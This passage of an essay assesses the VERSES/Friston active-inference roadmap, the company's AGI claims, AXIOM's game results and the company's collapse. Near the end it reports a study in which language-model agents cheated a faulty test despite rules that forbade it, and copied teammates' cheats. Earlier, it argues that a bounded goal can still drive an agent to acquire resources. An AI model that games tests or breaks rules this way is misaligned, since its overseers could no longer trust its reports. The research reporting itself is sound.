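| S1 | 2 years | December 2024 | 6 months | July 2024 |
| S2 | 4 years | December 2026 | 1 year | January 2025 |
| S3 | 8 years | December 2030 | 2 years | January 2026 |
| S4 | 16 years | December 2038 | 8 years | January 2032 |

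The thirteen months between versions explain only part of the shortening. On the old schedule, S2 would have been 35 months away in January 2024 and S3 83 months away. The revised version gives them 12 and 24 months. The original figures double at every stage, which suggests a rule of thumb more than four separate estimates. The new ones double twice and then quadruple, so Friston and colleagues must have reconsidered at least some of them. The passage that introduces the table is almost identical in both versions and doesn't mention the change.

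They may have decided they had been too cautious in 2022, or they may have been relying on unpublished work at VERSES. Either would be a legitimate reason to change a forecast, but they don't give their reason, so readers can't evaluate it.

Neither version specifies what the timeframe measures. In 2022 the theory and proof of principle for S1 were already "established", so its two years probably referred to deployment at scale. If so, the revised version predicts that AI that takes its users' perspective will be in practical use at scale by January 2026. Each figure could also be the time a stage takes after the previous one. The figures would then be cumulative, putting S4 in December 2052 in the first version (14 years later than counting from publication) and in July 2035 in the revised one. The "now" beside S0 makes it more natural to count from publication.

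The paper also includes no test for whether a stage has been reached. It specifies no task, score or number of users that would show whether S1 had been "deployed at scale" by July 2024.

Friston and colleagues published the revised version, with the shortened timetable, in the January to March 2024 issue of *Collective Intelligence*. They declared no potential conflicts of interest there, which is hard to understand given their ties to VERSES.

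Besides changing the passage on free energy, Friston and colleagues improved the paper in revision by adding a warning that a shared intelligence should avoid losing diverse perspectives and should avoid equilibria like those between predators and prey. The warning partly answers the objection about foxes and hares, but they don't explain how a network would avoid such an equilibrium.

### The company's manifesto

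VERSES (2022) announced the paper in a press statement on December 14, 2022. René, the company's chief executive, called it the first description of "a genuine path" to AGI and said the paper's science was the foundation of KOSM, the company's network operating system. According to the statement, KOSM enabled intelligent agents that could work together to improve "any application across any industry". In the paper's table, published the same month, even S1 was only "provisional" at scale, and proof of principle for S3 and S4 was "aspirational". The statement was also a notice to investors and ended by announcing a grant of 400,000 stock options to consultants.

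Stony Brook University, one of the co-authors' institutions, shared the news in *VERSES Publishes New Research Proposing Future Path for AI*. The article credits the newswire as its author and calls the paper "groundbreaking". A co-author's web page about the VERSES lab more fairly describes the paper as a statement of the lab's position on new kinds of machine learning theory.

In its plain-language executive summary, VERSES made the stages sound more impressive. It said an S1 system's ability to plan would let it "solve almost any problem", which would leave little for S2 to add. Friston and colleagues call their approach the most likely route to a "hypothetical" superintelligence, but the company said it was developing a type of AI "that will lead to ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

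The company also promoted the program's standards work. In June 2023 VERSES (2023) announced a report on AI governance with the law firm Dentons, which combined a survey of legislation with technical guidance from the Spatial Web Foundation.

VERSES used these ideas in a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* on December 19, 2023. In the advertisement, *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, René cited OpenAI's charter, which commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and wrote that VERSES qualified. DailyAI's *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023) reported that the company also put up a billboard outside OpenAI's headquarters that read "Got AGI? Would you like to?"

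René based the request on a "significant internal breakthrough" in making probabilistic AI tractable. René wrote that it made possible agents "matching and often surpassing" the best deep learning with orders of magnitude less data. But in a press statement the same day, VERSES (2023) said only that its agents "may soon be able to" do so. René also wrote that the company was still in the early stages of development, which is hard to reconcile with being close to AGI. In *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* (2023), the trade journalist Webb Wright pointed out that the letter gave few technical details.

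The letter mentions neither the white paper nor the stages. VERSES made the connection in its defense of the letter, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, which divides the breakthrough into three parts: active inference at scale, a set of faster inference methods that were mostly "still in progress", and the Spatial Web standards. The defense also cites the white paper for the view that AI research should aim at shared intelligence, not AGI in the sense of one centralized system. So the company was asking for help under a clause about AGI while arguing that AGI, as OpenAI understood it, was the wrong goal.

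The letter is easier to understand alongside the revised roadmap, which was published a month later. When René wrote to OpenAI, S2 was three years away on the 2022 schedule but about one year away on the revised one, which is at least consistent with a claim to be close to AGI. There is no evidence that either the letter or the revised roadmap influenced the other.

One of VERSES's two further arguments in defense of the letter was that language models train on far more text than a child hears. The company considered this decisive even if the models matched human performance. It is a good argument that the models don't learn as humans do, but it has little bearing on whether they could become generally capable, which is what OpenAI's charter is about.

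The other argument concerns safety. An active inference agent seeks homeostasis: it tries to stay within preferred conditions, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. VERSES calls such goals "intrinsically self-limiting", in contrast to maximizing reward without limit. This is partly right, because preferences are probabilities, so for a list of possible outcomes $\ln \tilde p(o)$ can never rise above zero, while a reward can in principle grow forever. However, many ordinary reward functions also have a ceiling (1 for a win and 0 for a loss, say), and a limited goal doesn't limit what an agent will do to secure it. An agent whose only goal is to keep a room at 20°C could go on acquiring backup power supplies, each of which makes a failure slightly less likely. VERSES adds that an agent's idea of homeostasis can evolve, which might prevent it from exploiting a badly written fixed goal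 but might also lead it away from what its designers wanted.

In February 2024 the company finally named some tests. VERSES (2024) said that over the following year it would publish results on image recognition, on Atari games learned from about 12 minutes of play, and on Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent problems. These goals had dates and scores, so outsiders could check them, and VERSES later cited the schedule in an update for investors. But the company didn't connect any of the three tests to a stage from S1 to S4. Melting Pot comes closest, because VERSES chose it to show the benefits of agents sharing beliefs.

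### Readers

There is little independent criticism of the white paper itself. Specialists had spent years arguing about the free energy principle, and the paper contained no new experiment for them to dispute. Much of the later research that uses the paper comes from its own authors, though Xu's work on tracking observations is an exception.

Friston discussed the paper in March 2023 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The discussion takes up just under nine minutes of a three-hour interview, according to the chapter list of MLST's *Prof. KARL FRISTON 3.0* (2023). Video Highlight's *KARL FRISTON*, a machine-generated summary that may contain mistakes, reports that Friston described the paper as a pragmatic attempt to work out how the theory would work in industry. The interview also covered satellite navigation, where belief sharing already exists, and the hope that the exchange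 between apps and their users would become more symmetrical. A navigation app might then ask drivers why they had left the suggested route, as well as telling them to turn around.

Other reactions were brief. The blog post *Active Inference Entrepreneurship*, from Psybertron, complains that hype about active inference was "mushrooming" and that the idea of a common modeling language was more than two decades old. In *More about Dr. Karl Firston, Chief Scientist at Verses AI*, posted to a mailing list about ontologies, John was unsure whether VERSES would succeed but considered its direction more promising than anything at OpenAI or Google. John argued that a design that ignores neuroscience is a dead end for AGI. This judgment concerns the company's general approach and would apply equally to many other brain-inspired projects.

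On LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, Roman Leventov listed the white paper among six papers that prompted the ideas in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*. Leventov and Rafael Kaufmann later proposed a related design, a network of models that would pool their inferences about the world. Their proposal is more useful than the direct reactions for judging the white paper because it suggests a different order of work.

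Friston and colleagues call a common language and protocol the "first – and key – step". The discussion of *Gaia Network* includes the opposite prediction, that startups will first build separate applications without a shared protocol and will take an interest in one only after they have grown large and can see the value of exchanging information. It still recommends working on a protocol in parallel, in case AGI arrives soon. The follow-up, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer*, written mainly by Kaufmann, predicts that such a network will emerge "by default" if enough AI systems come to use explicit models of the world.

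The history of the web partly supports both sides. People used HTML and HTTP for several years before the internet's standards body published specifications for them in 1995 and 1996, so the two didn't need a formal standard to be widely adopted. But early websites shared a language and a protocol from the start, because without them a browser couldn't have opened a page stored on someone else's computer.

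## What VERSES built, and the end of its AI research, 2024 to 2026

Under the revised roadmap, S1, S2 and S3 were due between July 2024 and January 2026. During those years VERSES developed Genius, a platform meant to help businesses make predictions and decisions under uncertainty, and tested its methods mainly on games. The best evidence of what it achieved is a paper its researchers published in May 2025. The company's Atari and Mastermind results come from blog posts, which are weaker evidence.

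### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an active inference agent that learns to play simple video games from screen pixels. Most earlier agents of this kind used a model built by hand for a single task. AXIOM starts with only the general assumptions that a scene consists of objects and that each object moves in a simple way until something disturbs it.

AXIOM has four parts, each of which sorts what it sees into clusters. One part groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types by color and shape. A third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing. The fourth uses the player's action and the nearest object to learn when an object will switch from one motion to another and when a reward will follow. If no existing cluster fits a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it tries merging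 similar clusters, which lets it learn from a few missed balls that the player loses points whenever a ball hits the bottom of the screen. To choose a move, it simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy.

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they designed themselves. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. They compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning systems known for learning quickly: BBF, which learns which actions pay without modeling the game, and DreamerV3, which does learn a model. They also ran AXIOM without the information gain term. Here are the average total rewards:

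| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | -90 | -71 | -90 | -114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | -1 | 14 |
| Cross | -68 | -7 | -48 | -27 |
| Drive | -49 | -32 | -37 | -45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | -26 | -21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | -55 | -43 | -96 | -55 |

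The standard version of AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in Aviate and Jump, and came last in Cross and Drive. These results don't quite support the claim by Heins and colleagues that AXIOM did better than both rivals, or about as well, in every game. Its wins in Gold and Hunt were very large because neither rival had learned much by step 10,000, though both rivals improved with more play.

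Surprisingly, removing information gain raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, even though information gain is the main thing that active inference adds to ordinary reward-seeking. Most of these differences are no bigger than the variation between runs, but the ones in Cross and Drive are. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity draws the agent toward informative states that lower its score. 10,000 steps may also be too few for the extra knowledge to improve the score. AXIOM beat both rivals in nine games without information gain, so the curiosity that the white paper presents as a consequence of first principles doesn't explain why AXIOM learned so fast.

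Merging clusters mattered more. Without it, the average fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, although it rose from -68 to -34 in Cross. Since merging makes the model simpler, this gives some support to the white paper's prediction that penalizing complexity would let agents learn from less data. The assumptions about objects probably helped a lot too, since the games' single-colored shapes mostly fit them and neither rival had them built in. Heins and colleagues name these hand-made assumptions as the main limitation of their work and leave harder games, such as Atari and Minecraft, for future work.

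AXIOM is also small, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. But its planning is slow. On the same graphics processor, AXIOM took 270 to 552 milliseconds per step for learning and planning together, about half of DreamerV3's time or less, but two to four times BBF's.

AXIOM belongs at S1 on the roadmap because it scores fixed sequences of actions, in which later actions don't depend on what earlier ones reveal. Friston and colleagues had already rated the proof of principle for S1 as "established" in 2022. AXIOM is a much better proof than they had then, but it isn't the deployment at scale that they seem to have meant in their timetable.

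### Atari and Mastermind

VERSES also tested Genius on Atari games, as it had promised in 2024. According to The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Genius Platform Outperforms Leading Algorithms In Atari 10K Challenge*, the company reported that Genius agents trained for two hours on several games and matched or exceeded leading models trained on ten times the data. The company compared Genius directly with IRIS, which uses the transformer architecture behind language models. It also reported perfect play at Pong. Researchers usually run this kind of test on 26 Atari games, so results on only several of them depend a lot on which games were used. Heins and colleagues list Atari as future work, so the result is little evidence of how well AXIOM would perform.

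The Mastermind test is easier to evaluate. One player has to find a secret sequence of four colors, chosen from six, and learns after each guess how many colors are right and how many are also in the right place. In December, VERSES (2024) reported that Genius had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview at this game. Early the next year the company repeated the comparison with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model that had just caused a stir. VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* reports that Genius solved all 100 of its games within ten guesses, while R1 solved 45 of 100. Genius took 3.1 seconds per game on a laptop chip, and R1 took more than 15 minutes. (The post's headline figure, "245x faster", is too low by its own numbers, which give a factor of about 294.)

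This comparison mostly shows that a specialized program can beat a general one at a small puzzle. There are only 1,296 possible codes, so Genius could calculate a probability for each and eliminate those that the feedback ruled out. Genius needed 5.6 guesses on average, while a strategy that the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in the 1970s always finds the code within five. A language model that can run code could also do the elimination with a short program, but R1 had no chance to do so in this test.

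The post does show an agent whose beliefs a user can inspect, as the white paper proposed. After every guess, the Genius agent's factor graph shows the probability it assigns to each code, whereas R1 at one point kept repeating a guess it had identified as wrong and wrote that it was confused. But Mastermind, like Gameworld, involves a single agent updating its own beliefs, so it is relevant to S1 at most.

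The white paper's central claim is about groups, but the main belief-sharing simulations by its authors and their colleagues had only two to four agents. These simulations are far from a network of people and machines, and they don't show whether the method would still work with agents that had to learn their own models, as AXIOM does.

### Genius and the Spatial Web standard

VERSES tested Genius in a private beta and planned a commercial launch for April 2025. In an investor webinar in February 2026, the company still described its 2025 work with customers as a "commercial beta program" (VERSES, 2026). James Hendrickson, the company's president, said the program had covered many industries.

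In May 2025 the IEEE (2025) approved P2874 as the "Standard for Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance". The standard is now active. The IEEE says its scope includes connecting devices such as drones and robots with software such as AI systems, as well as a common format for asking what lies within a given region of space. The Spatial Web Foundation (2025) said that the working group had spent five years on it. So the common language and protocol that the white paper called for existed less than three years after the paper appeared.

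However, a standard is only useful once many devices and programs follow it, and VERSES had perhaps the strongest reason of any company to adopt this one. The day after the foundation's announcement, VERSES (2025) said it expected to be the first to use the standard in a commercial product, Genius. Eight months later, Hendrickson told investors that the Spatial Web, along with robotics and supply chains, would "take a back seat" while the company concentrated on financial services.

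### The company runs out of money

The first public sign of serious trouble came on November 3, when VERSES announced layoffs, furloughs and deferred executive salaries (VERSES, 2025). It also announced a share sale with a "notional" value of C$14 million, but had received only the first C$700,000 by November 13 (VERSES, 2025). In December, the company raised another C$2.4 million in cash by selling convertible debt (VERSES, 2025).

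On January 16, VERSES (2026) said it was cutting its workforce by about half. Its shares closed at C$1.45 that day, which valued the company at about C$14 million. In the November sale, it had priced each share, bundled with half a warrant, at C$6. The revised roadmap had given January as the expected date for S3.

René and Mapes resigned on February 10, 2026, for what VERSES called personal reasons. David Scott, a board member who had worked in marketing at Amazon Web Services, became interim chief executive. At the webinar a week later, Scott said that an asset manager overseeing more than $100 billion had run three pilots with Genius and that this work had brought in recurring revenue since August. He also said Friston was still chief scientist.

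On June 18, VERSES (2026) announced that it intended to end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product development and the time it would take to earn revenue. Scott said the company had spent four months trying to raise money, merge or sell assets, but could not close a deal. Friston resigned, and the company gave no reason. Hendrickson and the chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, resigned over disagreements with the board, including over unpaid wages. At the start of July, the announcement was still the newest item on VERSES's news page.

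### Teams of language models

While VERSES was failing, other companies built large teams of AI agents out of language models. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running one of Anthropic's models wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and they started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that an earlier team had already proved. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

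Friston and colleagues were right that networks of agents would matter and that the agents would need some shared structure. When Anthropic first tried to produce the Fermat proof, its agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on helped them coordinate. For the 1,000-agent run, a shared database took over this role. Unlike the white paper's factor graph, neither needed to hold probabilities or pass beliefs.

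In other ways the team looks very different from what Friston and colleagues envisioned in the white paper. Its members all run the same giant model, so they are closer to the ant colony that Friston and colleagues rejected than to a network of individuals with different experiences. No researcher directed them during the run. They coordinated through written notes, database entries and code, although Friston and colleagues had doubted that natural language could serve AI agents without modification. Zhang and colleagues chose SQL, a database language from the 1970s, partly because the model could already use it. This fits the prediction in the Gaia Network discussion that developers would build first and worry about a common protocol later.

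Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because a proof checker accepts or rejects every piece of work. An agent doesn't need to know how confident its teammates are if it can check what they've done. Most human work has no such checker, or has one that makes mistakes.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when the check is wrong by giving agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. An OpenAI model working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that could see each other's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with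 a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This resembles the problem of the friends who repeat each other's reports, since one bad example can spread until it looks like common practice. Better information about where messages come from fixes double counting, but in Vaid's experiments it only partly fixed this problem. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in one model but only from 95% to 81% in another. The agents had read the rule and many still broke it, so better beliefs alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Their dispositions also mattered, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

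Vaid's results have limits. The first cheat was planted in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But the results suggest that the white paper was right to be concerned with how agents influence each other, even though these agents were a different kind from the ones it envisioned.

The white paper's later stages would also fill a gap in current multi-agent systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that true multi-agent systems "are still in their infancy", and Friston and colleagues wrote nearly the same about communication between AIs in 2022. Agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but they struggle as lasting peers with their own goals and no leader. The Fermat team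 avoided this problem by having a leader. S3 is supposed to be about taking another agent's perspective, so language models haven't simply made that part of the roadmap obsolete.

### What a defender can still argue

The company's failure doesn't refute the white paper's theory. The board's reasons were mostly financial, and companies with good technology also run out of money. Research on active inference doesn't depend on VERSES either, since most of the white paper's authors also had a university or research institute behind them. But the board also mentioned the state of product development. After several years of work, the company didn't have a product that brought in enough money to keep it going, which is at least weak evidence that the theory is hard to turn into useful software.

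A defender could add that VERSES had a tiny fraction of the money that went into language models, so comparing their results isn't a fair test of the ideas. Nobody knows what active inference would have achieved with the same investment. But the program's selling point was that it would need less data and fewer processors, so a small budget should have hurt it less than it would hurt most approaches.

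The better defense is that language models haven't removed the need for agents that learn quickly from little data. AXIOM supports this, though only in simple games. Halfway through one game, Heins and colleagues changed the shape or color of every object. The change of shape made little difference. AXIOM treated the recolored objects as new, and its performance dipped, then recovered as it learned about them. A robot in an unfamiliar building would need to adapt similarly. But the systems AXIOM was compared with also started each game with no prior knowledge, so the test doesn't show how it would compare with a language model that starts with a great deal of knowledge about games.

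At the February webinar, Scott argued that investment managers can't invest using a model they can't explain, and that active inference would show them how uncertain each prediction was. This would be useful only if the stated uncertainty were accurate, so that when an agent reported "elephant 0.8", there was an elephant about 80% of the time. The Gameworld comparison measured rewards and the Mastermind comparison measured solved games, guesses, time and cost, so neither tested this.
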